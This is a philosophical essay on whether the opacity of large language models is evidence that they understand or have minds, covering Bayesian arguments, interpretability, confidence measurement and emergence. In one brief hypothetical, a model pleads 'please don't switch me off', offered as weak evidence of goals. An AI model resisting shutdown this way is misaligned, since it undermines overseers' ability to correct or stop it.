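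Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, treat conversation as evidence, and draw a very ambitious conclusion from it. They begin with an ordinary observation. We ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and tells us that it is Paris. They then add some general connections:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them.
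- Answering a question is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

"Going Whole Hog" concludes that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. It treats ChatGPT's answers as evidence of a mind, without claiming that having a mind consists in answering questions. This is consistent with Block's machine, which looks up its answers in a stored list, being possible and having no mind. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent.

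One could accept that ChatGPT answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out what other people know the same way, for instance by testing students, and that without knowledge the model's run of correct answers would look like a fluke. The point about students is good, but the point about flukes is weaker, because a reliable process such as LOOK-UP can produce correct answers without luck, whether or not it involves knowledge.

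Much then depends on the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people detect minds with a success rate well over 99 per cent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a person for a refrigerator. They admit that ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, may have fooled some people, but only briefly. Their example is a vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a program and, after four sentences from ELIZA, called the exchange ridiculous and asked to talk in person. But he seems to have been annoyed with what he still thought was a person.

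A bigger problem is that our success rate at recognizing minds comes from cases like people, dogs, trees and refrigerators. Until recently, almost nothing except a human being could keep up a long conversation, so we have had very little practice at telling fluent things with minds from fluent things without them. Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that we detect people rather than minds, and reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that we don't judge by the body, but we may still judge by how something talks.

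It is reasonable to suspect Jones because there are few other reasons for standing over a corpse with a knife. If we learned that we had walked onto a film set, the same sight would be much weaker evidence against him. We need to know whether a language model's training similarly provides another explanation for its behavior.

### Other people's brains

Cappelen and Dever point out that humans are black boxes too. Nobody can fully explain how a brain produces a sentence, and it would be absurd to suspend judgment about whether your neighbour thinks until somebody can. This seems to me to refute the claim that we must explain a system's internals before attributing any mental state to it. But it doesn't support the argument that a model may well think because nobody can explain it. You believe your neighbour has a mind because she behaves as you do and is the same kind of creature, not because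 her brain is mysterious.

Grzankowski makes this point about children and crows, but a language model is a different kind of thing. Its training on human writing could also explain why its output seems human. A system with the goal of finishing a task might well write "please don't switch me off, I want to finish this", but so might one that has learned how characters in stories about robots tend to talk.

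The best reply is that training explains where an ability came from, but not what the ability is. Children learn to talk by listening to people talk, and we don't conclude from this that they are only imitating. Goldstein and Levinstein add that understanding may help a system predict text. Some grasp of physics would probably help it predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training could favour networks that acquire one. A model could therefore learn something from human writing and also understand it.

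This reply succeeds against anyone who concludes from the training alone that models understand nothing. But a model's output is still weaker evidence than a neighbour's, because training on human text could also produce humanlike output by shallower means. How much weaker depends on the behaviour. Human writing is full of people saying what they want, so a model's statements about its own wants are weak evidence of a goal. A correct solution to a new kind of problem is better evidence of understanding, because the training text contained no solution to copy. The comparison with other people therefore probably supports the claim that models understand certain subjects more strongly than the claim that they have goals.

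### Looking inside or watching more closely

Grzankowski concludes that testing a model as a black box is the wrong method, because a mimic could pass the tests. He illustrates the alternative, examining the model's internals, with research on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave some milk to", the model continues with "Mary". A competent speaker might infer this by noticing that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers found a circuit that does something much simpler. It finds the names, removes any that occurred twice, and outputs the one left. Grzankowski thinks this is closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thought.

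A behavioural test could have exposed the same weakness, for example by asking the model to complete "John and Mary were thirsty. Mary asked John for some milk, so John gave the bottle to". Both names occur more than once, so the rule leaves no name to output, though any reader would say "Mary". But it would be hard to think of this test without already suspecting the rule.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, want researchers to begin with behaviour. They are particularly worried about attempts to find beliefs with probes. A probe might show that a model treats a statement as true, but current probes are too coarse to show whether the model believes the statement or merely accepts it. A lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent and plan her case around it without believing it. We distinguish the two in people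 by changing the circumstances, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede would therefore vary a model's training, prompts, tools and conversation history, and observe what changes.

A good example comes from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to sense their surroundings, and shift the frequency of those fields when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They didn't realise that prey produce signals covering only a small area until they watched the fish hunt. When they tested signals like that, they discovered an entire filtering mechanism they had missed.

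So researchers can use behaviour to decide what to look for, just as they can use the circuit in GPT-2 to decide what to test. Each method seems to depend on the other, and Friedman and Duede agree that interpretability is worth pursuing. But they largely set aside whether models have mental states, and ask whether we can predict, steer and trust models. Behaviour may be enough to answer that, but it won't be enough to show that a model has beliefs if "belief" means an internal state with a certain role.

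Cappelen and Dever are more dismissive of looking inside. They argue that finding the right mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. A speaker might follow a rule of grammar using rough shortcuts that she has previously corrected against the rule, and anyone who examined her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. Finding a mechanism isn't sufficient either, because researchers supply the labels. If neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you wouldn't be thinking about Argentina. This is a fair warning about labelling a pattern by what it looks like, but it has less force against interventions. In the Dallas example, if swapping the Texas pattern for the California one changes the answer to Sacramento, researchers have used the labels to predict correctly what the network does with the patterns.

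### What we should find if a model understands

Freeborn gives an unusually exact account of what understanding requires inside a system, and our working definition is close to it. On his account, a system understands some property of a target to the extent that:

- it contains a part that serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target
- this internal model tracks the property without memorising it
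- stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target
- the system can use the model to derive, at least approximately, facts about the property.

EQUATION meets these conditions for falling objects. Its variable t stands for seconds, d stands for metres, and it derives one from the other. LOOK-UP fails because it memorises instead of deriving. The derivation condition also excludes cases where a researcher's probe can extract a fact that the network never uses, because then the researcher has derived the fact.

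Freeborn proposes testing for memorising by changing things that shouldn't matter and checking that the predictions stay roughly the same. A network that recognises cows should still recognise them on a beach. The more such changes it can withstand, and the more compactly it captures the regularities, the more it understands. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had excellent records of where the planets had been and could estimate positions between them. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood more still because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

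Freeborn thinks that neural networks often understand things in this sense, but in a fragmented way, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A network's internal variables often don't match the ones a scientist would choose, and the network relies on many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. He cites a small network that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it was given. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, so it had learned some regularity other than returning its input.

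If the hypothesis is right, researchers who examine a network's internals should often find the information they look for, but in an unfamiliar form. They should also find that several mechanisms contribute to what we would call a single task, and that damaging one often leaves the others intact. Some research on a network trained on the board game Othello suggests this. A single compact mechanism that handled a whole subject would count against the hypothesis for that subject. The hypothesis is hard to refute as a claim about networks in general, because almost any network will have some parts that work only locally. Freeborn also warns that language models need separate treatment, because whether they understand language is a different question from whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

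### What ignorance of the internals does to each claim

The table assumes that we have watched a model's behaviour carefully and know almost nothing about how it works inside.

| Account | What the attribution needs | Effect of our ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | A real pattern in behaviour | Leaves it untouched |
| Cappelen and Dever's argument | Ordinary observation, with no strong evidence against it | Leaves it untouched |
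| Functionalism | Internal states with the right causal roles | Weakens it |
| Representationalism | Internal states that carry information which the system uses | Weakens it |
| Freeborn's systematic understanding | An internal model that the system uses and hasn't merely memorised | Weakens it, though behaviour and size can rule out a pure lookup table |
| Grzankowski's view of intelligence | Evidence about how the system produces its answers | Blocks it if test scores are the only evidence |

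## Working out whether a failure to explain is evidence

If an account of understanding depends on what is inside a model, not knowing the model's internals leaves us less sure whether it understands. But people who argue from opacity usually go further and treat the failure to explain a model as evidence that it has a mind, or that it doesn't.

A fact is evidence for a claim if we would be more likely to observe it if the claim were true than if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more likely:

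likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false

To update on a failure to explain, we multiply the claim's prior odds by the ratio of the failure's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1, that a large trained network understands a subject. Suppose also that the probability that we would fail to explain such a network is 0.99 if it understands the subject and 0.95 if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so the odds become 1.04 to 1 and the probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.51.

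These numbers are only illustrative, but nobody can yet fully explain any large network, whatever it understands. Both probabilities should therefore be close to 1, and so should their ratio.

It isn't even obvious which of the two numbers should be larger. A network that understands a subject has an internal model of its regularities, which gives researchers something fairly compact to find. A network that relies on many unrelated shortcuts might need a separate explanation for each. If we swap the two numbers for this reason, the probability falls to 0.49.

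Anyone who treats opacity as evidence of understanding must also treat a successful explanation as evidence against understanding. On the original numbers, researchers would succeed in explaining the network with probability 0.01 if it understands and 0.05 if it doesn't, so learning that they succeeded should lower our probability that it understands from 0.50 to 0.17. This is odd, because the explanation might be that the network has an excellent internal model of the subject. The content of an explanation matters much more than the fact that someone found one.

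### Looking and not finding

John Locke named the argument from ignorance in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He used the name for a debater's demand that you accept his proof unless you can produce a better one. Logicians now mostly use it for the mistake of concluding that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Someone who concludes that an AI model doesn't think because nobody has shown that it does is clearly making this mistake, and someone who concludes that it may well think because nobody can show that it doesn't comes close to making it.

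However, arguments of this form are sometimes good. Irving Copi pointed out in *Introduction to Logic* (1953) that if qualified investigators would have found evidence of an event had it happened, and they find none, it is reasonable to conclude that it didn't happen. Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) puts this in terms of likelihoods. If finding a fossil intermediate between two species would support the claim that they share an ancestor, then failing to find one must count against that claim, though it may do so only very slightly, because few animals leave fossils.

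The same applies to searches inside a network. Suppose researchers are looking for a world model, an internal representation of the state of some domain that the network uses to produce its output. Before they look, the probability that the network has one is 0.50. The table compares two tests they might use.

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a world model that is there | 80% | 15% |
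| Reports one that isn't there | 10% | 10% |
| Probability after finding nothing | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Probability after a positive report | 0.89 | 0.60 |

With the strong test, researchers find nothing in 20 per cent of the networks that have a world model and 90 per cent of those that don't. The ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22, so a failed search lowers the probability that a network has a world model from 0.50 to 0.18. With the weak test, they find nothing in 85 per cent of the networks that have one and 90 per cent of those that don't. That ratio is about 0.94, which lowers the probability only to about 0.49. The researchers could report both results as "we found no world model", so we can't tell how much a failed search shows until we know the test's power, which is the probability that it finds a world model when there is one.

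Repeating a weak test helps only if the failures are independent. Ten independent failures of the weak test would lower the probability from 0.50 to about 0.36. But if ten groups use the same kind of probe, and it can't detect the form in which the network stores the information, they will all miss it for the same reason, and the tenth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The best way to estimate a test's power is to try it on networks that we already know have a world model.

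A failed search can also favour understanding, if the researchers were looking for a trick. Suppose we give probability 0.50 to the model understanding, 0.25 to it using one simple trick, and 0.25 to it using many shortcuts. Researchers then search for the simple trick with a method that would find it 80 per cent of the time and never reports one by mistake. If they find nothing, the probability of the simple trick falls to about 0.06, while the probability of understanding rises to about 0.63 and that of many shortcuts to about 0.31. Even ruling out a simple trick wouldn't show that the model understands, because it could still be using many shortcuts.

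This is probably the best version of the argument that a model has a mind because we can't explain its internals. But it relies on a competent search for something specific, and "nobody knows how these things work" doesn't describe such a search.

### What we already know about the system

Opacity may seem to be better evidence than this because we compare language models with simple programs written by hand, most of which we can explain. ELIZA's canned replies, for example, are easy to explain, and ELIZA understood nothing. So if all we knew about a program was that nobody could explain it, we might reasonably think it a little more likely to understand something.

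Suppose there are a thousand programs that all hold a conversation fairly well. People wrote 800 of them by hand, and none of those understands anything. The other 200 are large trained networks, 100 of which understand what they are talking about. Nobody can explain 300 of the hand-written programs, perhaps because they are old and badly documented. Nobody can explain 99 of the 100 networks that understand, or 95 of the 100 that don't.

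If we pick a program at random, the probability that it understands is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10 per cent. Learning that nobody can explain it raises the probability to 99 ÷ 494, or about 20 per cent. But if we already know that the program is a trained network, the probability is 50 per cent, and learning that nobody can explain it raises the probability only to 99 ÷ 194, or about 51 per cent.

Hans Reichenbach called this *screening off* in *The Direction of Time* (1956). One fact screens off another if, once we know the first, learning the second doesn't change the probability of the claim. Barometer readings are evidence about tomorrow's storm, but they add nothing if we already know the air pressure. Here the screening off is almost complete, because 99 and 95 differ only slightly.

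Everyone who argues about ChatGPT knows that it is a trained network, and we know roughly how large it is and what it can do. Larger networks tend to be both more capable and harder to explain, so a model's opacity might be some evidence about its cognition if we didn't know its size and abilities. Since we can take those into account directly, counting its opacity as well would mostly be counting the same evidence twice.

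### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

One recent argument ties opacity to ability much more tightly. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, compares language models with expert systems, the programs that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

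1. Assume that a language model can be fully explained.
2. This means that some set of human-readable rules completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
4. History and practice have shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

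Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities lie precisely in the part that no such rules can capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In step 3 it means any possible set of readable rules, however large, while in step 4 it means only the systems that engineers managed to write. The failure of those systems shows that interviewing specialists is a poor way to find the rules, but not that no rules exist. Cheng comes close to admitting this in discussing Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* whose every cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the direction of the muscle fibres, the wear on his blade and much else. Cheng says that a thick enough manual could in theory set all of this out, but that in practice nobody could write it. That is a claim about what people can do, and it might stop being true of language models as research tools improve.

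Cheng also argues that models won't be able to explain themselves. Cheng's reason is that, under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself. But Gödel proved that a consistent, sufficiently strong system of arithmetic can't prove every truth it can state, which doesn't stop it from describing itself. Many programs print their own complete code, and Gödel's proof works by encoding statements about a system within the system.

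Even if we accept every step, the proof shows only that the rules don't capture some of what a model does, not that the part they miss is the valuable part. An untrained network with seven billion random weights produces gibberish, yet by Cheng's definition it is just as hard to explain as a trained network of the same size, because a set of rules that reproduced its output on every input would be about as long.

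Cheng cites a 2025 result from algorithmic information theory that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about the model on some inputs. This more modest claim is probably true, but such an explanation can still explain the abilities we care about. Cheng accepts that partial explanations have scientific and safety value, and isn't arguing that models have minds. Someone arguing that they do would have to start from what models can do, which we know from observing them. Adding that nobody can explain those abilities would strengthen the argument very little.

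### Unstable credences and undercut evidence

Opacity can affect how much new evidence should change our confidence in a claim, even when it doesn't make the claim much more or less probable. Suppose you have tossed one coin thousands of times and know that it is fair. Another comes from a box of bent coins, and you don't know which way it is bent. Your *credence*, or degree of confidence, that the next toss will land heads should be 0.5 for each. If you then toss each coin three times and get three heads, your credence should stay at about 0.5 for the fair coin but rise to 0.8 for the bent one, assuming you started out considering every degree of bias equally likely.

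John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) as the weight of the evidence, and Brian Skyrms later called a credence resilient if it withstands new information. A credence about a language model's understanding is often like the one about the bent coin, because so much is left to discover that one good experiment could change it a lot. The strong test above, for example, would move a credence of 0.50 to either 0.89 or 0.18.

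When people say that a model "may well" think, they sometimes seem to be describing this instability, but their listeners hear a high probability. Those who say that nobody is entitled to an opinion make the opposite mistake, because an unstable credence is still a credence, and we can act on it. The instability gives us a stronger reason to look for more evidence before doing anything hard to undo.

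Opacity also makes it harder to know how strong our existing evidence is. John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* evidence, which counts against a claim, from *undercutting* evidence, which removes the support for it. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes that reason, but doesn't show that the wall is some other colour.

Suppose a model passes an exam that it would pass with probability 0.9 if it understood the subject and 0.3 if it didn't. If we started with a probability of 0.50 that it understands the subject, the pass raises that to 0.75. Then we discover that the questions and answers were in its training text, so it would have passed with probability 0.9 either way. The likelihood ratio is now 1, and we should go back to 0.50. People who conclude from a contaminated exam that the model understands nothing make the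 mistake of going lower.

A model's success at a task can also differ from the accuracy of its explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared the two when language models made choices in compiler optimisation and hyperparameter tuning (adjusting the settings that control how a program learns). In the area where the available measurements revealed little about the real causes, the rate of successful choices was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the area where the measurements revealed a lot, it was 30 points lower. The explanations were coherent in both areas.

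So a model's fluent account of why something worked isn't good evidence that the model knew why. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 61-point swing runs from 33 to 91 points, and the experiments cover only two areas. They don't show that the models understood nothing, since a model that explained a failure correctly got something right, even if it couldn't fix the problem.

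### Measuring a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024) closely examine undercutting of this kind in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Researchers often say that a model is, for example, 75 per cent confident of an answer. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean this literally, and that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They doubt that the usual ways of measuring credences work.

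The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. If you ask how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it might reply "75%". But programs usually pick a model's words at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them, so it might give a different figure if asked again. Researchers can deal with this by asking the model a hundred times who directed the film. If it names Fincher in 95 replies, they infer a confidence of about 95 per cent.

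The trouble is that the spread of replies depends partly on settings that the user chooses. The network gives each possible next token a score, x, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) ÷ Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two replies are possible, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88 per cent. At 0.5 it is 98 per cent, and at 2, 73 per cent. The weights and the question are the same each time, so it would be strange to say the model had become more or less sure.

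As a partial solution, Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, and from all possible tokens instead of only the most likely ones. They say that even then, nobody has identified a mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect a credence.

A third method is to skip the lottery and read off the probability of the token "Yes". But "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all express the same answer, so we have to add their probabilities. Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" also get some probability, so we have to exclude them and rescale the rest. Words like "probably" and "unsure" do express an attitude to the claim, but it is unclear how to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably" into a single degree of confidence. Rewording the question without changing its meaning may also change the probabilities.

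These objections undercut the measurements but don't show that models lack credences. They seem strongest against reading a precise number off a model. Random variation alone doesn't make a measurement worthless, and as Keeling and Street note, people's reports of confidence probably vary too. Not knowing the mechanism is a more serious problem. If we knew how a model arrived at "75%", we could work out the likelihood ratio by comparing how probable that reply would be if the model had such a credence and if it didn't.

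Checking whether the model is right about 75% of the time when it gives a confidence of 75% doesn't help much, because a model could pass by imitating a well-calibrated person. If it passes, we might still be justified in relying on its figures, whatever they indicate about its internal states.

### What opacity does to the observer

Our own impressions of a model are also evidence, but their source may undercut them. *Noosemia* traces the impression that a model has a mind partly to the model's opacity, and adds that this impression can later fade. The paper doesn't try to measure the impression or offer testable hypotheses.

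Psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to see minds in things they can't predict. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) traces the idea to David Hume, who thought that ignorance of causes leads people to imagine invisible minds at work. Waytz and his colleagues found that the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more they thought of the computers as having minds. In three further studies, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. In another, participants who were paid to predict what a robot would do described it in more human terms than the other participants did.

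The studies varied how predictable a machine was, or how much people wanted to predict it, and neither is quite the same as whether people can explain how it works. Most of us can't explain how a refrigerator works, but it behaves predictably and we don't feel that it has a mind. A language model may give predictable answers to simple questions even though nobody can explain how it produces them.

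According to *Mirages* (2023), psychologists have also suggested that people may see things as human by default and correct this as they learn more. If so, explaining how language models work might lead people to attribute less mind to them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched a video of up to five minutes that explained how a language model generates text. Others watched one that presented models as tools or as companions, or watched nothing. They all then rated how far models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

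The explanation made no detectable difference to these ratings, while the companion video raised the average to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than those who watched nothing (4.95 compared with 4.47). So a short explanation seems to have made people surer of their view without changing it.

This is some evidence against the idea that people see a mind in a model because they don't know how it works. But a five-minute video can explain only how models work in general. It can't explain the method a particular network has learned, because nobody knows that method, so the model was still mostly opaque to the participants at the end.

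The evidence on knowledge and familiarity is mixed. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical, but the study measured openness to AI rather than belief that it has a mind. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites a survey in which most American participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models, and those more familiar with AI did so more. But familiarity may come mostly from using a model, which people can do every day without learning how it works.

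Learning more about a particular chatbot can also affect people in different ways. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with a chatbot called Day. One participant said it had a mind of its own. The researchers then showed participants the hidden instructions and goals behind its conversations. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. But they had learned only what the researchers had told the model to do, not how the network did it.

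If opacity does make people see minds, it does so whether or not a mind is there, so the impression of a mind is weaker evidence that there is one. For example, ELIZA was opaque to many of its users but not to its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, who could have told them which rule had produced each reply. According to *Noosemia*, many of those users credited it with understanding and empathy.

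## Asking whether emergence adds anything

People who say that nobody can explain a language model often add that its abilities are "emergent". Philosophers and AI researchers use this word in several different senses, and in some of them a property can be emergent even when we know exactly how the system works. Some people nevertheless take the word as a hint of a mind, because it suggests that something new has appeared that the network's parts do not account for.

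### Nominal, weak and strong

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, starts from two things that people tend to believe about emergent phenomena. A tornado consists of nothing but air and water molecules, so it depends on them, but its behaviour also seems to be independent of them. It isn't obvious how both can be true. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, distinguishes three ways in which they might be:

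- In nominal emergence, a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. A cup of water is transparent, but a single molecule isn't.
- In weak emergence, a large-scale property follows from the small-scale facts, but one can derive it from them only by simulating the system.
- In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that no combination of its parts' powers could explain.

Nominal emergence is enough to answer one common argument against machine understanding. No single multiplication in a language model understands anything, but that doesn't show that the network doesn't, just as water can be transparent even though no single water molecule is. But nominal emergence is far too common to support the conclusion that the network does understand. Even a circle has it, since its points have no shape.

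Strong emergence would be much more dramatic. Bedau thinks it is logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic", and he found no thriving research that used it. Some philosophers invoke it to explain conscious experience, but conscious experience is not mentioned in either of our working definitions.

That leaves weak emergence. Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if and only if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's starting state, the rules that govern its parts, and anything that later enters from outside.

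### A pattern that people had to run

Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells follow the same rule. A live cell stays alive only if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive only if exactly three are.

A vertical line of three live cells turns horizontal after one step. The cells at the ends have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells to its left and right have three each, so they come alive. The next step turns the line vertical again. Since a million is even, we can tell that the line will be vertical after a million steps without simulating them, so this fact isn't weakly emergent.

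Adding one live cell to the right of the top cell and another to the left of the middle one gives the R pentomino. Its first step is still easy to work out. The middle cell has four live neighbours and dies, and two dead cells on the left have three and come alive, which makes six live cells. The pattern then spreads irregularly and produces gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally forever. Some patterns in Life never stop growing, and nobody could tell whether this was one of them without running it. The R pentomino settles down after 1,103 steps. Apart from the gliders that have escaped, only still and blinking patterns remain, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

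Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that one has to run the R pentomino to find out what it does. Conway proved that patterns in Life can work as a general-purpose computer, so no single method can tell us, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But a short argument could still work for the R pentomino in particular. Bedau still considers the claim well supported by experience, which is reasonable if the people who looked for a shortcut would probably have found any that existed.

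### Whether this is only ignorance

Bedau's definition of weak emergence concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people have found, so he denies that "weakly emergent" just means "too hard for us to work out". If someone discovered a short derivation of the R pentomino's fate, we would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent. Faster computers would make no difference, because even one of unlimited speed would still have to go through the 1,103 steps. Stephen Wolfram calls such processes *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no essentially simpler computation gives the same result.

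A process can therefore be weakly emergent without being opaque in every way. We know Life's rule completely, and anyone can check each step of the R pentomino on squared paper. An opaque process, in turn, need not be weakly emergent. A large network might learn to add without anyone being able to tell from its weights how it does so. If there is a short proof that these weights perform addition, we could derive the network's answers by adding the numbers, so the answers are not weakly emergent, even before anyone finds the proof.

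So our current failure to explain a network doesn't show that its abilities are weakly emergent. To conclude that they are, we would need some reason to think that no short derivation of them exists.

People may miss this because emergence has a rival definition. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a large-scale phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. What is unexpected varies from person to person. A model's ability to write poetry may well be emergent in this sense, but from that we learn more about our expectations than about the model.

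Some philosophers think that Bedau's definition is also about what we can know. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, reserves the term "metaphysical emergence" for things that depend on their material parts but are distinct from them and have distinctive effects. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, reports Wilson's objection that derivability is a question about knowledge, and that a thing could be underivable while being nothing over and above its parts. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, answers that weak emergence involves a distinctive kind of complex pattern in nature's causes that exists whether or not anyone tries to explain it.

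Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, supports Bedau with a computer science result that Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published in 1992. The result concerns a collection of simple machines, each of which holds one of several values. At every step, a global rule counts how many machines hold each value and then sends them all a 0 or a 1, which determines how they change. If the rule treats all the values alike, for instance by sending 0 whenever every value is equally common, the machines' state far in the future can be computed efficiently. If the rule singles out particular values, predicting their state is "PSPACE-complete", which means that no efficient general method exists unless some assumptions that most computer scientists accept are false. This difference between the two kinds of rule would remain even for a being with unlimited intelligence.

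This seems to be a good answer to the charge that weak emergence merely reflects human limitations. It is less useful for judging a particular system, because a class of problems can be hard in general and still contain many easy cases. It also doesn't provide the distinctness Wilson asks for, but claims about AI don't need that. As Bedau points out, a wave consists of nothing but water and can still knock down a sandcastle. A world model that consists of nothing but activations could similarly affect what a network does.

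### Slime

Weak emergence is not sufficient for understanding or for having a goal, as a slight change to Life's rule shows. In what Bedau calls 2-2 Life, a dead cell comes alive, or a live cell survives, if exactly two of its neighbours are alive. Almost any starting pattern produces a random-looking "slime" of live and dead cells, which spreads in all directions at one cell per step. Finding out exactly which cells will be alive after 1,000 steps requires running all 1,000, so the result is weakly emergent. Yet nothing in the slime represents a subject or steers towards an outcome.

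One might reply, with Berenstain, that the slime shouldn't count as emergent. Berenstain would add a condition to Bedau's definition: the large-scale state must also be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that, like Dennett's real patterns, it has a description shorter than a list of its cells. For example, listing the cells of a 12-by-12 grid one at a time takes 144 bits. If only 28 of them are black, we can number all the possible grids with 28 black cells and give the number of the one we mean, which takes about 100 bits. (Berenstain puts the figure at 29 bits, but that is too few to specify where the black cells are.) A completely random grid has no such shorter description.

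However, the new condition doesn't clearly exclude the slime. As an objective measure of compressibility, Berenstain uses the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. After 1,000 steps the slime may cover about four million cells, but a very short program can produce it, because the program only has to state the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. The slime is therefore extremely compressible by this measure, even though it looks random. Huneman instead proposes filtering out patterns that contain no regular regions, though he doesn't expect this to catch every random one. Even a perfect filter wouldn't exclude traffic jams, which are orderly and plausibly weakly emergent but don't think.

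Weak emergence might still be necessary for a mind. Bedau (1997) argues in *Emergent Models of Supple Dynamics in Life and Mind* that the patterns in mental life are too loose to state precisely, and that living things show a similar looseness. This suggests that human minds are weakly emergent, but not that every possible mind must be. The program EQUATION, which predicts how far an object falls, understands falling objects to a small degree on our working definition, even though anyone can derive its answers from one short formula.

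Weak emergence seems not to be necessary for thinking either. Suppose someone found a short way to derive your neighbour's beliefs from the state of her brain. It would be strange to conclude that she had never believed anything. So even if EQUATION is too simple to count, learning that a network has weak emergence would tell us little about whether the network thinks.

Emergence matters more for the opposite argument, that we can't attribute anything to a network until someone has explained it. If "explained" means "derived from the weights without running the network", nobody will ever explain a weakly emergent ability, however good interpretability becomes. But we could still know that the network has it. For example, 2-2 Life almost always produces slime. People learned this by running the system from many starting patterns, not by deriving it from the rule, and Bedau regards it as a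 law of that system.

He also shows how we can tell such a law from an accident. A messy pattern in Life might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders. A "glider gun", a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, will also emit six, but it will emit six more if something destroys the first six. Many differently built guns would do the same. To explain the gun's behaviour, we need to know that it is a gun, and a history of each cell leaves this out. Similarly, if a model keeps finding new ways to finish a task when we block the old ones, we have better evidence that it has a goal than if it finished the task once.

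### Abilities that appear in larger models

AI researchers usually mean something else by "emergent". In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't have predicted it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

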